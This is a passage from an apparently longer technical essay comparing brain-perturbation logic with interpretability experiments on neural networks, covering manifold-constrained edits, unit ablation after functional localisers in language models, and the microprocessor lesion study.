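The MANCE++ paper attributes the gains to the manifold constraint, but its comparison also changed the step size. MANCE++ chooses a multiplier for each state so that the state moves a suitable distance, while the unconstrained version used the average multiplier, 29.31, for every state. Equal average multipliers don't give equal distances. Suppose half of the states need a multiplier of 10 to move 1 unit, and the other half need a multiplier of 1. With the average, 5.5, the first half move 0.55 units and the second half move 5.5, for an average of about 3. If the unconstrained version otherwise followed the same rule, it may have done more damage partly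 because it moved some states much too far. Moving each state the same distance in both versions would separate the effect of the constraint from that of the step size.

The researchers measured what probes could decode from the edited states, but did not put those states back into the models. The results suggest that on-manifold edits preserve more information about other concepts, but they do not show whether these edits also do less general damage to behaviour.

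The constraint worked less well when concepts were correlated. For the image model, when the control concepts were those least correlated with the target, MANCE++ could stay within a 1-point limit for 39 of 40 attributes and a 3-point limit for all 40. With the most correlated controls, it could do so for 19 and 34 attributes. One such pair was being male and wearing lipstick, which had an absolute correlation of about 0.80. If two attributes rarely vary independently in natural images, the manifold has few states where one changes without the other, so removing one while staying on the manifold tends to change the other.

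### When two variables always move together

In the extreme case, a state h = (a, b) has a = b in all natural activity. Let the output be a. The table shows what three possible readouts would do, starting from (1, 1).

| State after the perturbation | Output is a | Output is b | Output is (a + b)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The three readouts agree in every natural state, so no experiment that stays on the manifold of the pair can distinguish them, however many trials it has. Changing b alone moves the pair off the manifold and distinguishes them. If the output stays at 1, the readout ignores b, so this off-manifold null result is informative.

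Jazayeri and Afraz count off-manifold nulls among the least informative results, because the perturbation may have missed the code or put the system in a state it can't process. The state (−1, 1) is a good control here because it is exactly as far from the manifold as (1, −1) but does change the output. If unnatural disagreement between a and b were enough to block any effect, changing a alone should have had no effect either.

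The control isn't perfect, because the readout may follow a different rule off the manifold. Suppose a and b both start at 1, and the readout averages them when they differ by less than 0.5 but otherwise uses only a. Moving b to −1 has no effect, and moving a to −1 has its full effect, just as if b were idle. But moving b to 0.8 lowers the output to 0.9. The experimenter should also try small changes, which stay closer to natural activity, and measure the output precisely enough to detect their effects.

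One could reply that the experimenter can stay on the manifold. Both 1 and −1 are natural values of b, so changing b alone is on-manifold for b, and it breaks the correlation with a as a randomised experiment should. Jazayeri and Afraz recommend this strategy, and resample ablation uses it. It works when b has its own units and the readout treats b the same way whether or not a agrees with it.

It fails when the same units carry both variables. Suppose the system stores them as n1 = a + b and n2 = a − b. In natural activity a and b are always equal, so n2 is always 0. Changing b alone from 1 to −1 raises n2 to 2, which puts the perturbation off-manifold even for that single unit. No choice of units allows b to be changed separately while keeping activity natural.

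A stricter standard of naturalness doesn't help either, because it would rule out nearly all tests of single components. Li and Janson describe a statistical method that replaces a variable's value only with values that occur alongside the current values of all the other variables. If two variables are always equal, the only value allowed for either is the one it already has, so the replacement does nothing. They point out that a neuron's activity can usually be worked out almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer. Nearly any change to a single component therefore produces an unnatural combination.

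Sometimes the experimenter can separate the variables by changing the inputs. In "The boy with the keys locks the door", the subject and the noun nearest the verb differ in number, whereas in simpler sentences they are the same noun. With enough sentences of the longer kind, all four combinations of singular and plural become natural, and the experimenter can change one number without leaving the manifold. This is impossible in the four-unit example, because h1, h2 and h3 always copy the same stimulus and no input can separate them.

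### Natural states missing from the sample

Every method here that relies on a manifold estimates it from a limited sample. Avitan and colleagues used 7,200 training examples for each language-model setting. A sample of that size has about a 49% chance of missing a kind of state that occurs once in 10,000 inputs. If that kind of state appears once or twice, its nearest neighbours are mostly other kinds of states, so the directions computed from them describe the wrong part of the manifold. The researchers acknowledge that their estimate gets worse where natural states are sparse or the manifold is strongly curved.

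Training on a billion states makes gaps less likely, but the usual checks wouldn't reveal any that remain. Luo and colleagues compared samples of 50,000 states, which would usually contain no example of something that happens once in a million tokens. The Fréchet distance also depends only on means and covariances, which rare states hardly affect. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their curves through averages, so the curves leave out even the ordinary variation between prompts with the same answer.

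If the estimated manifold omits a rare state, a constrained intervention will avoid that state or move activity away from it. An experiment on a behaviour that depends on the state could then give a null result because the method excluded the relevant activity. An unconstrained intervention might reach the state and produce the behaviour, but a distance measure would classify the state as off-manifold.

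The same uncertainty applies to hidden pathways. A unit that is inactive on every benchmark prompt may still be active on unusual text, and its effect would then be rare but natural. The experimenter can search for inputs that activate it, but as with dormant changes, finding none only puts an upper bound on how common they are in the kind of text searched.

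## What carries over from brains to trained networks

Most parts of Jazayeri and Afraz's framework have a counterpart in a trained network, but some of the matches are loose.

| In a brain | In a trained network | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Unit, or a direction that combines many units | Nothing settles which of these is the right element |
| Natural patterns of the chosen neurons | Natural activations at one site, such as the stream after layer 10 at the last token | A model handles far more kinds of input than an animal does in one task |
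| Moment in the trial | Layer and token position | The computation advances along both |
| Behavioural manifold | Output probabilities on ordinary prompts | A written answer is a long chain of such outputs |
| Off-target effect | Change in a second variable that shares the direction | No physical distance separates the variables |
| Secondary effect | Change in later layers | This is often the effect that the experimenter wants to measure |

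At each step, a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which is far more detailed than an animal's lever press. But many benchmarks check only which of two sentences the model assigns a higher probability. A badly damaged model still assigns one of them a higher probability, so it scores about 50%, as random guessing would, even if it would produce nonsense when generating text freely.

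### No columns to stimulate

In area MT, cells that prefer the same direction of motion sit together, so even a crude current can leave activity near a natural state. A standard language model has no such grouping, because the order of units in an MLP layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the units along with their weights gives the same network, so exciting 40 neighbouring units is no better than exciting 40 random ones and mostly pushes activity off the manifold.

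The experimenter has to find out separately which units belong together. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, compare the search for neurons that each stand for one concept with an old hypothesis that the brain has "gnostic cells", each firing only for something very specific, such as one's grandmother. They point out that networks spread features over many neurons and that one neuron can help represent several concepts. The right element might be a neuron, a group of neurons or a whole layer, and Davies and Khakzar say there is no generally accepted way to decide which neurons matter for a given question.

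The units of a residual stream are partly arbitrary. Suppose a stream has two units and stores a variable s in the first, so its state is (s, 0), and the next layer reads the first unit. If we rotate the stream by 45 degrees, the state becomes (s/√2, s/√2), and the next layer reads s by adding the two units and dividing by √2. Both versions give the same output for every input, but setting the first unit to zero removes the whole variable from the original version and only half of it from the rotated one.

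The hidden units of an MLP layer are less arbitrary than the axes of the residual stream, because the layer applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately. Training may also favour some axes of the stream, but the experimenter has to check this.

Working with directions avoids the problem because a direction rotates with the stream. But the experimenter must learn the direction from the model's activity. If they choose it for its effect on the output, the search may find a route the model doesn't normally use, as it did in Liu and Chen's benchmark with planted pathways.

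### What exact control solves

Experimenters can control perturbations of a trained network exactly, which rules out failures like the muscimol injections into CIP that had no effect on two days out of ten. They can also easily run thousands of trials. Because the weights are fixed, the network can't learn a new strategy during the experiment, whereas a monkey might after its LIP is silenced.

The biggest advantage of working with networks is probably that an experimenter can rerun a trial exactly. A network can process the same prompt with and without the perturbation, and the difference between the outputs is the effect on that prompt. In an optogenetic experiment, a mouse does each trial only once, so the experimenter can't observe what it would have done on that trial without the light and can only compare averages over different trials.

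Suppose the correct answer's lead over its rival varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3. A perturbation lowers the lead by 0.5 on average, and this effect has a standard deviation of 1. If the experimenter used 100 prompts with the perturbation and 100 others without it, the standard error of the difference would be about

√(9/100 + 10/100) ≈ 0.44

and the effect would be hard to distinguish from zero. Running the same 100 prompts both ways gives a standard error of 1/√100 = 0.1, so the effect is five times its standard error. Some sampling error remains, because the experimenter still wants to generalise to other prompts. Reruns are also exact only if the hardware and software stay the same. In one of Liu and Chen's configurations, changing the graphics processor greatly changed the counts.

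In a trained network, the experimenter can record every unit after the perturbed layer and clamp any of them. If holding a later layer at its original values removes the effect of a perturbation, the effect passed through that layer. A similar test in a brain would require a second, equally precise perturbation at the same time. Secondary effects are therefore easy to measure in a network. However, the clamp may itself create an unnatural state, and it can still be hard to tell which effects belong to the normal mechanism.

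An experimenter who can control a network's activations exactly may still not know where the manifold is. A few hundred stimuli can define a monkey's task, but a language model may receive almost any kind of text, so even a billion recorded states, which is feasible to collect, may not cover the manifold. Jazayeri and Afraz expect off-manifold perturbations to be more useful where researchers already understand the relevant manifold systematically. Researchers lack that understanding for most language model behaviours, and a perturbation that has no effect in the contexts they test may still have one in other contexts.

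### A localiser followed by a lesion

Neuroscientists identify the human language network by what it does, using a functional localiser. This experiment compares brain activity while people read sentences with activity while they read lists of made-up words, and the researchers select the regions that respond more to sentences.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same method to language models. They used 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words, and recorded every unit at the output of every block (an attention layer with its MLP layer). A model with 32 blocks and 4,096 units per block has 131,072 such units. The researchers ranked them by Welch's t,

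t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

where m₁ and s₁ are a unit's average and standard deviation for sentences, and m₂ and s₂ are those for the made-up words. A high t means that the unit distinguishes the two conditions consistently, even if the difference is small.

They then ablated the top 0.125% to 1% of units in ten models and tested the models on three sets of language tasks. As a control, they ablated equal numbers of units drawn at random from the remaining units, three times for each model. Ablating only the top 0.125%, about 164 units in the 32-block model, caused a large drop in performance. Cohen's d, which measures the size of an effect relative to the spread of the data, was 0.8 for these units and 0.1 for random units.

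The damage was obvious in the models' writing. In one demonstration, all five models normally continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". With a random 1% of units ablated, four still did, and the fifth wrote about a lazy lamb. With the top 1% of language units ablated, all five wrote nonsense, such as "foolfoolfoolfool".

This is strong evidence that the selected units matter more than typical ones, but weaker evidence that they specialise in language. People with damage confined to their language areas can largely keep their ability to do arithmetic, reason and understand what others believe, which is a major reason for regarding those areas as a language network. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that the same test isn't possible in their models. Every task arrives as text, so a model that cannot understand sentences fails them all. The model experiments therefore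 have no counterpart to the shoe trials in the experiment on the monkeys' face area.

Among the language tasks, performance fell much more on judging whether sentences were acceptable and on judging sentiment than on two tasks that involve inference, perhaps because the inference tasks also rely on other units. The smaller loss could also occur if the model was already close to guessing on those tasks.

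### Are these ablations natural?

Ablations commonly set units to zero. Ablating 1% of the units this way sets about 41 units per block to zero at once, for every token. This is almost certainly off-manifold, even though zero may be an ordinary value for any one unit of the stream. If each unit were near zero on 10% of tokens, independently of the others, all 41 would be near zero together on one token in 10⁴¹. Real units are not independent, but the combination must still be extremely rare.

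Ablating random units did little harm, even though it creates equally improbable combinations of activations, so an unnatural combination isn't enough to explain the nonsense. But this control matches only the number of units ablated, not how far the residual stream moves. If the selected units typically have values around 3 and the random ones around 1, zeroing 41 selected units moves the stream by about 19, while zeroing 41 random ones moves it by about 6. A better control would use random units with typical values similar to those of the selected units.

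Resample ablation would also keep each unit's value natural on its own. If the new values came from a sentence with a plural subject and the model then chose a plural verb, that would suggest the units specify grammatical content, which text such as "foolfoolfoolfool" cannot show.

*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) comes closer to this kind of test by reporting how often ablation changed the part of speech. Ablating key neurons did so 46.3% of the time for verbs and 59.2% for adjectives, compared with 4.5% and 4.1% for random neurons. These figures don't show whether ablating the verb neurons leaves nouns unchanged, which is the comparison needed to establish that the effect is specific.

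### Where the same method gives mixed results

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried the localisers for two other human brain networks. The multiple demand network responds more to hard problems than to easy ones, and they located its counterpart by comparing hard with easy arithmetic. The theory of mind network helps people reason about what others believe. Its localiser compares ten stories about false beliefs with ten about photographs or other records that are out of date.

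Ablation had the expected pattern of effects in only three of ten models for the first network and four of ten for the second. The researchers sorted the models by result before averaging them, so some might have ended up in the successful group by chance. This makes a significant effect within that group weaker evidence than it looks.

A larger follow-up was less encouraging. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They ablated the top 1% of units by setting them to zero, and as controls ablated the least active 1% and 15 random selections. Ablating the top units did not cause a significantly larger loss than the controls on any of the six benchmarks. On a benchmark of mathematical problems, ablating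 the least active units did significantly more harm than ablating the top or random units. On all three theory of mind benchmarks, ablating units from the arithmetic localiser had a larger effect than ablating those from the theory of mind localiser.

The null result for the top units does not show that models lack specialised units for these abilities. Zeroing units moves activations off the manifold, other units may compensate, and comparisons across 11 models, or 5 for the benchmarks with images, could miss a moderate effect. The localisers also used few stimuli. The measure was sensitive enough to detect damage from zeroing some units, at least on the mathematical problems.

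Setting the "least active" units to zero may have caused harm because of how the units were ranked. Values in the stream can be negative, so if the ranking used signed values, the lowest-ranked units may have been strongly negative, and setting them to zero would be a large change. Whether or not this is the cause, the results are evidence against treating a unit's response in a localiser as a measure of its causal importance. Jamaa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion.

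### Lesions in a microprocessor

Nobody knows the correct list of language units, so these experiments can't reveal how often lesions mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried methods from neuroscience on a chip that engineers fully understand, the MOS 6502. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it started three Atari games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They altered one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of the game.

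| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

A neuroscientist might be most interested in the 186 transistors that affected a single game, since some of them look like "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call this finding grossly misleading. The transistors belong to circuits for simple operations that any game can use, such as adding two digits. If Donkey Kong is the only game that needs one of these operations before its first frame, damaging the circuit for it stops only Donkey Kong.

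The number of apparently specialised transistors therefore depends on the number of games. Suppose each game has a 50% chance of needing a certain operation while it starts. With three games, the chance that exactly one needs it is 3/8, or 37.5%. With ten games, it is 10/1,024, or about 1%. Adding games would make most of these "specialised" transistors look more general without any change to the chip.

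The null results are ambiguous too. Jonas and Kording call their method lesioning, but they forced each transistor permanently on, which is more like stimulation. On is one of a transistor's two normal states, so the perturbation is on-manifold for each transistor considered by itself, and it changes nothing when the transistor would have been on anyway. Some of the 1,565 transistors may already be on whenever they matter during start-up, and forcing them off might have stopped a game. Others may matter only after the first frame, or forcing them on may cause errors that don't prevent the chip from drawing it.

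A perturbation at a higher level would reveal much more. The chip keeps numbers in registers, each built from many transistors. If an experimenter changed a register from 12 to 5 just before the chip added it to 20, the result would be 25 instead of 32. Both 12 and 5 are natural values for the register, and the result changes as expected if the register represents one of the numbers being added. In Jazayeri and Afraz's analogy, the register is a cogwheel and its transistors are atoms. But the experimenter would first have to know that the chip has registers.

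When Jonas and Kording recorded activity in a microprocessor, five transistors they selected as examples responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none was directly involved in setting it. They also summarised the activity of all the transistors with six components, some of which tracked real signals such as the chip's clock, but the components gave little insight into how the chip processes information. Jonas and Kording note that they recorded only the start of three games, so many of the chip's operations could not appear in the data. A manifold estimated from such recordings would also miss those operations.

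### Objections to the comparison

Jonas and Kording list many differences between brains and processors. Brains are noisy, highly parallel and able to reorganise after damage, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. They urge caution about generalising, but argue that most of these differences should make the processor easier to analyse, so there is no obvious reason to expect a method that fails on the processor to succeed on a brain.

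That reply is less convincing for redundancy, because a method designed for a system that tolerates damage may do badly on one that doesn't. In the small network studied in *Using a Simple Neural Network to Delineate Some Principles*, silencing 10% to 75% of the units in a layer generally wasn't catastrophic and did more damage on difficult choices. In the chip, 44% of single-transistor alterations stopped every game. Like the small network, language models generally tolerate losing random units, but losing a few selected units can ruin their output.

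*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* uses Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study to question the practice of perturbing elements one at a time. Local damage can change activity far away, even in places with no direct connection to the damaged site, so the elements are not independent. Jonas and Kording tested every transistor and still didn't learn how the chip works, which contradicts the common assumption that enough single perturbations will overcome this problem. On this view, the experiment is evidence against single lesions but not against perturbing combinations of elements.

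*From Action to Cognition* defends lesion studies on different grounds. It argues that their main contribution has been to separate mental functions by finding patients who lose one ability and keep another, which doesn't require each function to have its own place in the brain. Wrongly calling something a "Donkey Kong transistor" is an error about location, so it doesn't directly threaten this use. But separating functions depends on well-chosen tasks, and playing a whole game involves too many operations. Jonas and Kording similarly suggest that lesion results would be more meaningful if the processor repeated a single mathematical operation.

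The scale of the damage also matters. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an earlier thought experiment, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer in different places. She picks out the few with a specific video problem and finds that their damage overlaps at the video card. Her conclusion that the card is necessary for video is correct, unlike the idea of a transistor for Donkey Kong, because a video card is a part with its own function. But she still doesn't know how the computer works, which is the point of the story. Jonas and Kording likewise accept that removing a whole graphics chip might locate a function, but deny that this amounts to understanding. A researcher who ablates 1% of a language model's units doesn't yet know whether they form a part like the video card or are more like a collection of transistors from many different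 circuits.
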